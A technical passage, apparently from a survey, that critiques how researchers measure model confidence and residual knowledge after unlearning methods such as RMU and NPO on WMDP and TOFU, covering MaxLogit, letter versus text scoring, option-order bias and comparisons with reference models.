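Dang and colleagues used all 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, leaving out chemistry because it has no public forget set. Their prompt has a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:", with no worked examples. Each model then wrote 30 tokens, always choosing the token with the highest logit, so MaxLogit at each step is the logit of the chosen token. That gives up to 97,800 values per model.

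The base model's MaxLogit values were widely spread. After RMU at layer 7, they were more concentrated and roughly normal, with a lower peak. Accuracy also fell to near chance on WMDP but changed little on MMLU. Dang and colleagues take the lower peak to mean that the RMU model is less confident in the tokens it writes.

The narrower spread fits the paper's prediction that RMU makes the logits cluster, while the lower peak is a separate finding. The base model's values may also be widely spread simply because they mix questions it answered correctly (about 1,675) with questions it answered incorrectly (about 1,585).

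Dang and colleagues plotted the distributions for four values of the scale c but describe the same contrast with the base model for all four. They do not report how c changed the peak or width of the MaxLogit distribution, so their suggestion that a larger c makes the logits more random remains untested.

Only one of the 30 tokens is likely to be the answer letter. The other 29, about 97% of the data, come from whatever the model generates next, such as an explanation or another question. The two models' contexts also differ once they generate different tokens. If the RMU model starts to generate nonsense, that nonsense becomes part of its context, which alone could lower its later logits. Giving both models the same text and comparing their logits at each position would remove this difference.

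### Missing controls

Dang and colleagues did not measure MaxLogit on questions about retained topics. RMU might have lowered it there too, in which case the drop would not be specific to the forgotten knowledge. The small change in MMLU accuracy does not rule this out, because accuracy stays the same when all the logits fall together. Steering can also affect topics it does not target. When Dang and colleagues used Adaptive RMU at layer 7 to make Zephyr-7B forget high-school economics, accuracy fell from 58.0% to 27.0% on economics and from 58.9% to 39.4% on the retained MMLU subjects.

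We don't know what MaxLogit would look like in a version of Zephyr-7B that had never learned the topics, because there was no such reference model to measure. *RESTOR* (2024) starts with a clean model that can serve as a reference, corrupts some of its facts through further training, and then tries to unlearn the corruption. For facts that the clean model gets right and the corrupted model gets wrong, it compares the probabilities that the clean, corrupted and unlearned models give to the original answers, the corrupted answers and random ones. Gradient ascent and NPO both lowered the probability of the corrupted answers to near the clean model's level. We need the clean model to tell whether the probability fell by the right amount.

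The 1,585 questions that base Zephyr-7B answered wrongly could serve as a rough substitute for a reference model, without further training. If low MaxLogit reflects missing knowledge, the base model's MaxLogit should be lower on these questions than on the rest, and the RMU model's values should resemble those lower values. The comparison is imperfect because the base model may know something about a question it gets wrong.

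Dang and colleagues present the MaxLogit distributions as plots, without means, standard deviations or a measure of overlap, so readers cannot tell how large the shift was relative to the spread, or how often a single MaxLogit value would identify the model it came from. They also give no softmax probabilities, which would show whether all the logits had shifted down together.

The paper's appendix covers three more models, but it reports only their accuracy after unlearning with Adaptive RMU. At layer 7, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.8% to 26.1% in Yi-6B, from 71.2% to 29.3% in Llama-3-8B, and from 67.3% to 26.3% in Mistral-7B. The fall in accuracy is therefore not limited to Zephyr-7B, but the appendix doesn't show whether MaxLogit also fell in these models.

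The Yi-6B results could serve as a control. Training at layer 7 or 9 reduced biology accuracy to about 26%, but training at layer 8 left it at 63.3%. If MaxLogit tracks forgetting, it should fall after training at layer 7 or 9 and stay about the same after training at layer 8. A similar drop in all three models would suggest that the training lowers MaxLogit whether or not the model forgets.

### Answer letters after NPO and RMU

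Fan and colleagues compared the logits of the answer letters A, B, C and D on the WMDP biology questions in three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct: the base model, one unlearned with NPO and one unlearned with RMU. They also compared the four highest logits across the whole vocabulary.

NPO pushed the logits of all four answer letters close to zero and made them nearly equal. The NPO model's top four logits were much higher than those of the base model or the RMU model, but they belonged to meaningless tokens, so the model was unlikely to output any of the letters. Letter scoring ignores every other token, so it still picked the letter with the slightly higher logit, and accuracy was near chance.

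After RMU, the logits for the answer letters kept roughly the same overall distribution as in the base model. The model still gave the options distinct scores, but their order changed, and the correct option no longer usually scored highest.

The table uses invented numbers to show how simplified versions of these patterns affect the confidence measures. The base model's letter logits come from the photosynthesis example, where A is correct. One other token represents the rest of the vocabulary.

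| Pattern | Logits of A, B, C, D | Other token's logit | MaxLogit | Top letter's share of the four | All four letters' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20, 18, 17, 17 | 12 | 20 | 81% | over 99% |
| Flat letters, as after NPO | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 30 | 30 | 27% | almost 0% |
| Reordered letters, as after RMU | 17, 18, 20, 17 | 12 | 20 | 81% | over 99% |

The model with flat letter logits looks almost as unsure as possible if an evaluator compares only the letters. But its MaxLogit has risen from 20 to 30, and it is nearly certain of its next token. An evaluator who treated high MaxLogit as a sign of knowledge would conclude that this model knew more than the base model. In the reordered case, the answer has changed from A to C, but every confidence measure is the same as before. The pattern in the real RMU model was less clean, since Fan and colleagues also found changes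 in the relative sizes of the letters' logits.

The RMU model's ranking of the answer letters could still contain information about the right answer, even though its accuracy is near chance. An accuracy of 27% means that the correct option ranked first about as often as it would by guessing. If it ranked second much more often than third or fourth, the logits would still carry some knowledge of the topic. Counting how often the correct option took each rank would test this.

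### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities always add up to one, so if training makes some text less likely, other text must become more likely. An unlearning method that only lowers probabilities does not specify which text that will be.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) works through the simplest case. Suppose training lowers the logit of one target token and leaves the gaps between all the other logits unchanged. As the target's probability p_t approaches zero, the probability p_s of any other token s becomes

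p_s / (1 − p_t)

In the photosynthesis example, A starts with 81%, B with 11%, and C and D with 4% each. Driving A to zero raises C and D to 21% each and B to 58%, so the model now favors a wrong answer, although the relative probabilities of B, C and D haven't changed. When the model writes freely, the second most likely word may be a synonym of the target, so the model can still express the same fact.

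Gradient ascent also changes the gaps between the other logits, however. If a training step of size 1 could adjust the logits directly to lower the target's log-probability, it would reduce the target's logit by 1 − p_t and raise every other token's logit by that token's own probability. Once A's probability is close to zero in the example, a step raises B's logit by about 0.58 and those of C and D by only about 0.21 each. The gap between B and the others therefore grows with each step, and B eventually has nearly all the probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It shows that the most likely output other than the target always gains probability, and that the effect is stronger when the target is already unlikely.

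The same calculation suggests why MaxLogit can rise after NPO, which pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but less strongly. In the calculation, lowering the target's logit raises the others, and their increases add up to exactly the target's decrease. The balance won't be exact in real training, which changes parameters that many tokens share.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked how the probabilities of responses changed during training. Gradient ascent and NPO both at first raised the likelihood of responses that were already probable, often paraphrases of the text being suppressed. These responses later became improbable under gradient ascent, as the model broke down, but stayed probable under NPO. A model trained with NPO in this way would stop using the original wording but still give the information.

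Fan and colleagues found that the most probable tokens after NPO were meaningless ones rather than paraphrases. Their forget set may explain the difference. It consists of running text about biosecurity, so training repeatedly lowers the probability of ordinary scientific words. Tokens that almost never appear in such text are rarely targets, and they can gain probability each time training lowers that of a sensible word. The retain set came from Wikipedia and would do little to prevent this on a virology question. Together, the two results suggest that which tokens gain probability after NPO depends on the forget set and on how long training continues.

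RMU's loss does not include output probabilities. When the correct answer loses probability, which tokens gain it depends on how the later layers respond to the altered hidden states. The loss does not require the probabilities of the four answer letters to fall together, so it is not surprising that the two methods leave different patterns.

### What the models wrote

Fan and colleagues use the term "entailment score" for the share of written answers that contain the correct fact, given earlier for the base model, NPO and RMU. The judging model classifies each answer as implying the correct answer, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score counts only the answers that imply it.

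| Model | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 |
| ELM | 0.38 |
| RMU | 0.16 |
| NPO | 0.02 |

ELM (erasing via language modelling) trains the model to match the outputs the original model gives when a prompt tells it to answer as a novice.

These written answers were still partly constrained, because the question listed the four options and two examples showed the answer format, a letter followed by the option's text. A model with no knowledge of biology could therefore score about 0.25 by following the format and copying out an option at random.

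RMU and NPO score too far below that figure for missing knowledge alone to explain, since a model that was otherwise intact should do better than 0.16 and far better than 0.02. Most likely, both models often failed to write a usable answer, which fits the meaningless tokens at the top of NPO's logits. Gibberish and fluent wrong answers both count as failures, so a lower entailment score can reflect more damage as well as more forgetting. ELM's 0.38 is above the guessing level, so that model could probably still identify some correct answers.

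Results on other tasks also point to damage. Fan and colleagues found that NPO and RMU kept similar overall ability on multiple-choice tests of general skills, but NPO did much worse on tests that required written answers, including following instructions and solving school mathematics problems. They repeated the comparison of accuracy, entailment and general ability on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, but not the logit measurements, so the evidence on how NPO changes the letters' logits comes from one model.

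### Reconciling the two results for RMU

Both RMU results could be true in a single model. If RMU left MaxLogit unchanged at the answer letter but lowered it by 3 at each of the next 29 tokens, the average over all 30 tokens would fall by 2.9. That is close to the drop Dang and colleagues observed, and the result at the answer letter would still match what Fan and colleagues found. In the RMU example from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model wrote ordinary words that did not amount to an answer, which is at least compatible with this explanation.

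The difference could also come from the models or the training. Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct have different later layers, which may turn similar hidden states into different logits. Dang and colleagues trained for 500 steps on biology and cybersecurity together, while Fan and colleagues unlearned biology alone, with 125 steps in their main setup, though they took some methods' settings from earlier work. If RMU moved Llama's hidden states only part of the way to the target, the answer letters' logits could stay closer to their original pattern. Measuring MaxLogit in both models, separately at the answer letter and at later tokens, would show which explanation is right.

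If the hidden states did collapse almost completely in Llama, each letter's logit should be nearly the same for every question. The model would then give the same letter almost every time, though its overall profile could still resemble the base model's. If the ranking of the letters instead changed from question to question, the output would still depend on the question, unlike in the ideal case on which Dang and colleagues base their prediction.

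*Beyond Forgetting* does not compare MaxLogit or the letters' logits, so it cannot settle the matter, but it shows that models steered in similar ways can behave very differently with similar WMDP accuracy. Many of its experiments use a variant of RMU that adds a vector to each original hidden state instead of replacing the state with a fixed target. With a random vector, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.0% on WMDP and refused 4.8% of harmless instructions. With a vector associated with refusal, it scored 31.8% and refused all of them. The second model must have given the words that begin a refusal much higher logits, relative to the alternatives, than the first did.

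Different random vectors can also produce different results. *Beyond Forgetting* reports on two versions of Mistral-7B steered with random vectors, which scored 25.5% and 25.3% on WMDP. When asked to label film-review sentences as positive or negative, one gave unusable replies to 0.5% of the negative sentences, and the other to 93.2% of the positive ones. The comparison is inexact because the sentences were different, but the base model gave almost no unusable replies to either set. The logits of a single RMU model may therefore reflect its particular vector and training settings as much as the method. Repeating the MaxLogit experiment with several random vectors would show how much the peak moves when the method and questions stay the same.

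## How the choice of scoring changes the result

A model can look confident or ignorant depending on which tokens the evaluator compares. In the photosynthesis example, lowering the logits of A, B, C and D to 12, 10, 9 and 9 left A with 81% of the four letters' combined probability. Suppose one other token, perhaps the start of a refusal, has a logit of 16. Over all five tokens, A has 1.8% of the probability and the other token has 97.8%.

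The 81% is the probability the model gives A when it has to pick a letter. It is evidence about whether the model can still tell the options apart, so it is the figure needed to study what knowledge remains. The 1.8% is how often the model would begin its reply with A if it sampled words in proportion to their probabilities, which is the figure needed to study what users will see. A paper that reports "confidence in A" without naming the competing tokens could mean either.

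The choice affects entropy in the same way. In the example, entropy is 0.97 bits over the four letters and 0.17 bits over all five tokens. Unlearning researchers use both versions. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) rescales the probabilities of the option letters to sum to one and computes entropy from those. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy of the first token over the whole vocabulary. They found it was extremely low after gradient ascent or NPO, because a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant, had very high logits. After NPO, entropy over the letters alone should be close to its maximum, because the four letters have nearly equal probabilities.

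### Letter scoring and text scoring

Feng and colleagues define two ways to read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In letter scoring, the prompt p contains the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The model's answer is the letter it considers most likely to come next:

answer = the ℓ in {A, B, C, D} with the highest Pr(ℓ | p)

In text scoring, the prompt q is the question alone, and the evaluator computes the probability of each option's full text, a₁ to a₄, as a continuation:

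answer = the a in {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄} with the highest (1/|a|) · log Pr(a | q)

Here |a| is the length of the option, and log Pr(a | q) is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the preceding tokens. Each extra token can only lower this sum, so long options would be at a disadvantage without the division by length.

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens can change which answer scores highest. Suppose a model is asked which gas plants absorb, and it assigns a probability of 25% to "oxygen", a single token, 20% to "carbon", and 90% to "dioxide" after "carbon". "Carbon dioxide" then has a probability of 18%, so "oxygen" scores higher on summed log-probability (−1.39 against −1.71). "Carbon dioxide" scores higher on the average per token (−0.86 against −1.39) because "dioxide" is so easy to predict after "carbon".

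Letter and text scoring also test somewhat different abilities. With letter scoring, the model sees all the options and can rule out implausible ones, but it has to match the right option to its letter. With text scoring, the model doesn't see the alternatives, and an option's score depends on its wording as well as its truth. A model could therefore do well on one and badly on the other, even though the facts stored in its parameters are the same.

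Feng and colleagues took models unlearned with RMU and NPO, trained them further on retain-set data, and tested them on the WMDP biology questions. With letter scoring, accuracy tended to return to the base model's level, which suggests that the knowledge had survived unlearning. With text scoring it did not, particularly for NPO, which suggests that much of the knowledge was gone.

A similar gap appeared when each question followed an optimised string of tokens, which may itself add information. Accuracy was 53.9% with letter scoring but 26.3% on the model's freely written answers. The 26.3% is close to the guessing rate only if the prompt lists the options for the model to copy.

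In a third experiment, they searched for a short string that would make the model answer correctly when added to the end of the prompt. They counted a success if the string was shorter than a fixed limit. They tested three versions of Zephyr-7B on the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject, using three definitions of a correct answer.

| What counts as correct | RMU's success rate against the base model | NPO's success rate against the base model |
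|---|---|---|
| Correct letter ranks first among A, B, C and D | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Correct letter ranks first in the whole vocabulary | Much lower | Much lower |
| Model writes the text of the correct option | Lower | Higher |

The first two definitions differ only in which tokens compete with the correct letter, but that difference turns a slight effect of unlearning into a large one. Under the third, NPO seems to make the correct answer easier to obtain, though this depends on how the results are summarized. Feng and colleagues also report the length of the answer divided by the length of the shortest string that produced it, a ratio that is higher when the answer is easier to extract. The median on the biology questions was 2.50 for the base model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. By this ratio, NPO made the answers harder to extract, even though the success rate had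 risen on the same writing task.

The question format also affects the measured error rate. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested unlearned models on forgotten claims in four formats and found higher error rates on true-or-false and assertion-and-reason questions than on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank ones. These rates are hard to compare because a model that guesses at random gets about half of true-or-false questions wrong, but about three quarters of four-option questions.

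Some researchers avoid choosing between scoring an option's letter and scoring its text. *RA²* (2026) scores the two together as one continuation and reports this alongside freely written answers. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) uses a second model to judge written answers, partly because scores based on token probabilities are unstable when the options are reordered. Using a judge removes that instability from the scoring, but the model being tested may still write a different answer when the order changes.

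### Answers that are not a letter

Letter scoring always produces an answer, even when the model would have written something else. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the visible output on the WMDP biology questions. The paper counted an output as valid only if the next token was exactly A, B, C or D, so refusals, explanations and gibberish were all invalid.

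The base model, Zephyr-7B, answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. After RMU, only about 40% of the answers were valid, and about 40% of those were correct. After ELM, about 90% were valid, and about 30% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored each invalid answer at 25%, the expected score for guessing, which brought both methods to about 30% overall.

Other ways of treating the invalid answers would have led to different conclusions. The table applies three rules to these rounded figures.

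| Treatment of invalid answers | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 40% | 30% |
| Count each as a 25% guess | 31% | 30% |
| Count them as wrong | 16% | 27% |

The RMU model seems to have more knowledge than the ELM model if we leave out invalid answers, but much less if we count them as wrong. The guessing rule gives the two models similar scores, although the ELM model usually follows the answer format and the RMU model usually doesn't.

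The 40% accuracy on RMU's valid answers is well above chance, and Jang and colleagues take it as some support for the idea that unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge at the output. But the questions that received valid answers are not a random sample. RMU may have affected them less, perhaps because their wording was less like the forget set, and so left both the answer format and the knowledge in place. If so, we can't assume the same accuracy on the other questions.

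The questions with valid answers may also have been easier to guess. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models can use shortcuts to answer many WMDP biology questions without the relevant knowledge. Removing those questions left 868 of about 1,270. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) reports a similar problem with TOFU's multiple-choice questions. Gemma 2 9B got more than 60% of them right without any training on the fictitious authors, because the phrasing gave many answers away.

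A useful check would be the base model's accuracy on the questions that the RMU model answered with a letter. A drop from 80% to 40% would be a large loss, but a drop from 45% to 40% would mean RMU had removed very little there. Average confidence needs the same check, since averaging only over valid answers leaves out most of this model's responses.

Letter scoring avoids the selection problem because it uses every question. Jang and colleagues found that accuracy measured from the letters' logits correlated strongly with accuracy measured from the visible output. They concluded that the logits were not meaningfully more informative than the output, and that the models were not hiding knowledge by refusing or breaking the format.

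Rough arithmetic for RMU supports the same conclusion. When the model outputs a letter, that letter also has the highest logit of the four, so letter scoring and the visible output agree on those questions. The model outputs a letter on 40% of questions and is right on 40% of those, which contributes 16 percentage points of accuracy. If letter scoring gives about 30% overall, the other 60% of questions contribute the remaining 14 points, which is an accuracy of about 23% on those questions. So when the model wrote something other than a letter, its top-ranked letter was right about as often as a guess. This is evidence against the idea that it knew those answers but failed to write them in the required form. It doesn't rule out knowledge that affects the ranking of the letters without putting the right one first.

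### Which tokens count as the answer

A model that starts its reply with "The answer is A" has answered the question, but its first token is "The". Easley and Farquhar argue that the answer letters' relative probabilities at the first position are still meaningful even then, provided the model is reasonably good at following instructions. Unlearning can damage that ability, so an evaluator needs to check that the model still follows instructions well enough.

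Ordinary further training can also move probability away from the answer letters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes two small models that were trained further on chemistry text, with no attempt at unlearning. On 60 questions, the total probability of the four letters fell from 59.9% to 13.5% in one model and from 85.7% to 12.3% in the other. The most likely tokens became ones that start prose sentences. Adding any of six phrases that committed the model to giving an answer raised the first model's score from 40.1% to about 56%.

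RMU and NPO often train on running text to make a model forget WMDP topics. A fall in the total probability of the answer letters could therefore come from the kind of text used in training, whether or not the model has forgotten anything. Training a copy of the base model on similar text about another subject would show how much of the fall to expect from the kind of text alone.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a simple check of whether restricting the choice of tokens changes the result. Its yes-or-no questions had the options A and B, and the evaluators compared only those two letters. The top token in the whole vocabulary was also A or B for all 384 prompts, so the restriction had changed nothing. That model had not undergone unlearning. For the RMU model that Jang and colleagues tested, the same check would have failed on about 60% of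 the answers.

MaxLogit is also affected when the first token is not an answer letter, because it is then the logit of a refusal, a filler word or a nonsense token. Pooling many tokens, as Dang and colleagues did, makes the model's answer even harder to isolate. An evaluator who wants to study that answer should record the logit of the chosen letter separately.

Several tokens can stand for the same option, such as "A", "a" and "A" with a space before it. Suppose the probabilities are 35% for "B", 30% for "A", 15% for "a" and 5% for "b". B is the top answer if we count only capitals, but A leads by 45% to 40% if we add the two forms of each letter. Easley and Farquhar saw many cases in which combining equivalent tokens changed the top answer. They do not give the share of questions affected or say whether the cases came from unlearned models.

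They describe this step as summing logits, although their example adds probabilities. The two methods can give different results. Suppose the logits are 12 for "A", 2 for "a", 10 for "B" and 9 for "b". The logits sum to 14 for A and 19 for B, so B scores higher. But a logit of 12 corresponds to a much higher probability than 10 or 9, and the two forms of A together are more than five times as probable as the two forms of B. Adding probabilities is correct because "A" and "a" are two ways to give the same answer.

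Raw logits are also unreliable for scoring options with several tokens. Adding the same constant to every logit at one position doesn't affect the probabilities there, but it does change the sum of logits across the option. An option with more tokens could then score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to its probability, so text scoring has to use log-probabilities.

### Option order and preferred letters

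Language models often pick a particular letter or position regardless of the options' content. The small models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* chose the first letter shown about 95% of the time, and adding worked examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning did not fix this. In *Provenance and Authorization*, swapping the two options changed the model's answer in 18 to 28 of 32 cases, depending on the prompt, even though its first token was always a valid letter.

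A preference for options in a certain position can produce high confidence without any knowledge. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question and would give all four options the same logit, except that it adds 3 to whichever comes first. The first option then gets a probability of e³ / (e³ + 3), or 87%. Across many questions, the model would have an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy near 25%. Unlearning that strengthened this preference would raise confidence even as knowledge was lost, while unlearning that weakened it would lower confidence, which an evaluator could mistake for forgetting.

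Showing the options in every rotated order removes the bias in this example. Each option comes first in one of the four rotations, so each receives the extra 3 once and the four totals are equal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds up each option's log-probability over the four rotations and takes the highest total as the answer. This works as long as the preference for a position is about the same in every rotation.

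Rotating the answer positions doesn't remove clues in the options themselves. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on legal questions with only the options visible and put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. Nova Pro clearly preferred certain positions, but its accuracy averaged over the four placements was 27.1%, within the margin of error of chance. Other models could still recognise correct answers from the options alone, and how strongly a model preferred certain positions did not predict how well it did this. Unlearned models could use similar clues on WMDP, since many of its biology questions allow shortcuts.

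None of these three studies used unlearned models. The closest evidence on whether modifying a model changes its preferences comes from work on quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. Storing them with 4 bits per parameter significantly changed how often each model chose the first option. The rate rose in five models and fell in three, by up to 11 points. On one set of questions, one model's rate rose by 59.5 points.

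When a model is modified, the measured change in its score is the true change plus any change in the measurement error. An error that changes with the modification can create an apparent effect or reverse a real one, whereas a constant error can only make a real effect look smaller. This applies to unlearning because training may alter a model's preference for certain answer letters as well as its knowledge.

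Abbas and colleagues also show how a shift in a model's preference for one answer can distort a measure of confidence. In one small model, calibration error on a set of yes-or-no questions rose by 15.4 points after 4-bit quantization. The model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones even before quantization, but its share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19% afterward. When the researchers corrected for that shift, calibration error fell by 3.1 points instead of rising.

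### An "I don't know" option

Adding a fifth option such as "I don't know" may help separate ignorance from a wrong belief, because a model that has lost a topic could choose it instead of guessing. Gu and colleagues tried this on unlearned models with the WMDP biology questions, always placing the new option last, as E. As a control, they replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California.

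The base Llama-3-8B model chose option E for 12.1% of questions when the option was "I don't know" and for 2.4% when it was an irrelevant sentence, so the option's meaning made a difference. After NPO, the rates were 71.0% and 71.1%, which shows that the model was choosing option E regardless of its content. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, the NPO model would have seemed far more willing to admit ignorance than the base model.

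Gu and colleagues used several prompt formats that differed in details such as line breaks, lower-case letters, or labels like "alpha" and "beta" in place of A and B. A model trained with a variant of NPO chose "I don't know" 57.14% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 49.49 points across the formats. These figures would result if the model chose "I don't know" for every question in four of the seven listed formats and for no question in the other three, in which case its choice would depend entirely on the prompt format.

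They also shuffled the added option among all five positions. Random choice would select it 20% of the time.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| Refusal training | 22.4% | 19.6% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that NPO's preference for "I don't know" came from its position. The RMU and NPO models also picked the irrelevant sentence, a remark about Californian weather, nearly as often as they would by chance. Someone who could read but knew no biology would almost never pick it as the answer to a question about viruses. The models' answers therefore seem to depend only weakly on the content of the options, which a loss of biological knowledge alone would not explain. For RMU, this fits the prediction that forget-set questions should all produce similar logits.

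The test is therefore more useful for detecting damage to a model than for detecting real ignorance of the topic. An intact model that had lost the topic should choose "I don't know" often and the irrelevant sentence rarely, wherever the evaluator places them. None of the unlearned models in the table showed this pattern.

### Lettered and cloze scoring on the same questions

The order of the options cannot affect text scoring, also called cloze scoring. Abbas and colleagues compared it with letter scoring (which they call "lettered scoring") on the same models and questions before and after quantization.

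The table shows how much the choice of scoring can affect the result. It gives the change in one 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy after 4-bit quantization, on questions where the model had to pick a correct answer over a false one.

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cloze, average log-probability per token | +9.8 points |
| Cloze, summed log-probability | +0.8 points |
| Letters, original option order | −13.6 points |
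| Letters, average of two option orders | −7.3 points |

All but the +0.8 were statistically significant. Depending on the scoring rule, a researcher could report that quantization helped this model, made no difference or harmed it.

The disagreement was not limited to one model. Across 64 comparisons, the changes measured with cloze and letter scoring had a correlation of only 0.10. Abbas and colleagues estimated that random noise would limit this correlation to about 0.77. Averaging letter scores over every rotated order of the answer options raised it only to 0.13, so position preference did not fully explain the disagreement.

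Position still had a very large effect in some models. On the same kind of question, the correct answer always came first in the original order. The smallest model scored 97.5% with letter scoring in that order, but 0.5% when the researchers reversed the options. Its cloze score was 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. On a set of easy science questions, however, four of the eight models scored higher with letter scoring than with cloze scoring.

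Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for small models, under more than one way of adjusting for length. Most unlearning experiments use models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters, which usually handle lettered options better than models below 2 billion, so the recommendation may not carry over. The study shows that modifying a model can change its cloze and letter scores differently, but it included no unlearned models, so it does not show how large the difference is after RMU or NPO. Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the scoring rule matters after unlearning, though their clearest contrasts come from models they had trained further or given an optimised string.

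### What a study should report

Much of the uncertainty would disappear if studies published the score of every option for every question, as Abbas and colleagues recommend. Readers could then apply a different rule without running the models again. For a claim about confidence after unlearning, the following details matter most, for both the base model and the unlearned model:

- **Tokens compared.** The study should give confidence among the option letters and over the whole vocabulary, with the total probability of the letters. It should state which token positions it used, whether the figures are logits or probabilities, and how it combined equivalent tokens.
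- **Invalid answers.** It should give the share of outputs that were not a valid option and the rule for scoring them. If it reports accuracy or confidence on valid answers alone, it should include the base model's results on the same questions.
- **Scoring rule.** It should report letter scoring, text scoring and freely written answers side by side. Feng and colleagues propose a table of this kind to show whether knowledge that seems absent in one format appears in another. For text scoring, it should include both summed and average log-probabilities.
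- **Option order.** It should average over all rotations of the options and report how often the model chose each position. If it adds an "I don't know" option, it should also test an irrelevant option in the same positions.
- **Retained topics.** It should apply the same measures to questions the model is still supposed to answer. A similar change there would point to altered formatting, letter preference or general damage.
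- **Numerical precision.** It should run both models at the same precision. Abbas and colleagues found that merely regrouping the questions processed together changed 0.8% to 6.4% of answers in a common 8-bit format, but at most 0.6% at 16 bits.

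## Comparing confidence with a model that never learned the topic

Comparing an unlearned model with its base model shows whether confidence has dropped, but not how far it should have dropped. The target is the confidence of a reference model that never learned the topic, and this confidence may be well above the minimum.

### Why lower is not always better

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) ran several unlearning methods on a version of Llama 2 7B trained on Harry Potter chapters and recorded the average probability each model gave to the correct answers.

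| Model | Questions on the forget set | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.594 | 0.669 |
| Reference model | 0.289 | 0.745 |
| NPO | 0.250 | 0.446 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.030 | 0.196 |
| RMU | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A forget-set score can be too low. The reference model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.289 without training on those chapters. Some answers are probably easy to guess, and Llama 2's original training data probably included text about Harry Potter. RMU's score was the lowest, far below the reference model's, and the model also completely lost the retained material. Hu and colleagues count a forget-set score below 30% of the reference model's as severe over-unlearning.

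A model can also be fairly confident about something it never learned. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained three reference models on TOFU without the forget-set authors, changing only the random seed. They asked each model for the occupation of one missing author's father. The correct answer is civil engineer. The table converts some of the resulting log-likelihoods to probabilities.

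| Answer | Reference model 1 | Reference model 2 | Reference model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 15% | 41% | 18% |
| A professional photographer | 2% | 1% | 3% |

A model never trained on the author put about 72% of its probability on its ten most likely answers. After NPO or refusal training, the unlearned models gave each answer in the table a probability of less than one in a million, so they were far less likely to guess than the first model.

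Cho and colleagues conclude that reference models produce similar guesses whatever the seed. The table supports this only partly, since the first answer's probability ranges from 0.2% to 30%. A single reference model therefore gives a rough target, and training several shows how much variation to expect.

### TOFU's truth ratio and the KS test

Maini and colleagues built a comparison with a reference model into TOFU in 2024. For each question they compute a truth ratio, which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of the right one:

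R = (average over the wrong answers â of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)) / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here q is the question, ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and |ã| is its length in tokens. The exponent adjusts for length, as in text scoring, by giving the typical probability per token. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrase and five wrong answers in the same form. For example, if the paraphrase gives an author's primary genre as historical fiction, a wrong answer gives it as romance.

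Suppose a model's typical probability per token is 0.8 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong ones. The truth ratio is then 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and any value below 1 means that the right answer is more probable. If unlearning halves both probabilities, the ratio is still 0.5, so a general loss of confidence does not count as forgetting. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase of the right answer because fine-tuning may have made the exact training wording unusually probable. They avoid raw probabilities because these can differ even between two models that never saw the forget set.

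We then compare the unlearned model's truth ratios over the whole forget set with the reference model's, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which works for any score, including confidence. Suppose the reference model's confidence on five questions is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the unlearned model's is 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. For each level of confidence, we calculate the share of each model's answers at or below it.

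| Confidence level | Reference model, share at or below | Unlearned model, share at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The KS statistic S is the largest gap, here 0.6. It measures the size of the mismatch but not its direction. Here the unlearned model is less confident than the reference model, but a model that had kept too much confidence, with values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, would also get 0.6.

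The test then turns S into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of scores came from the same distribution. With n scores from one model and m from the other, the usual approximation is

p = 2 · (e^(−2t²) − e^(−8t²) + e^(−18t²) − …), where t = S · √(nm / (n + m))

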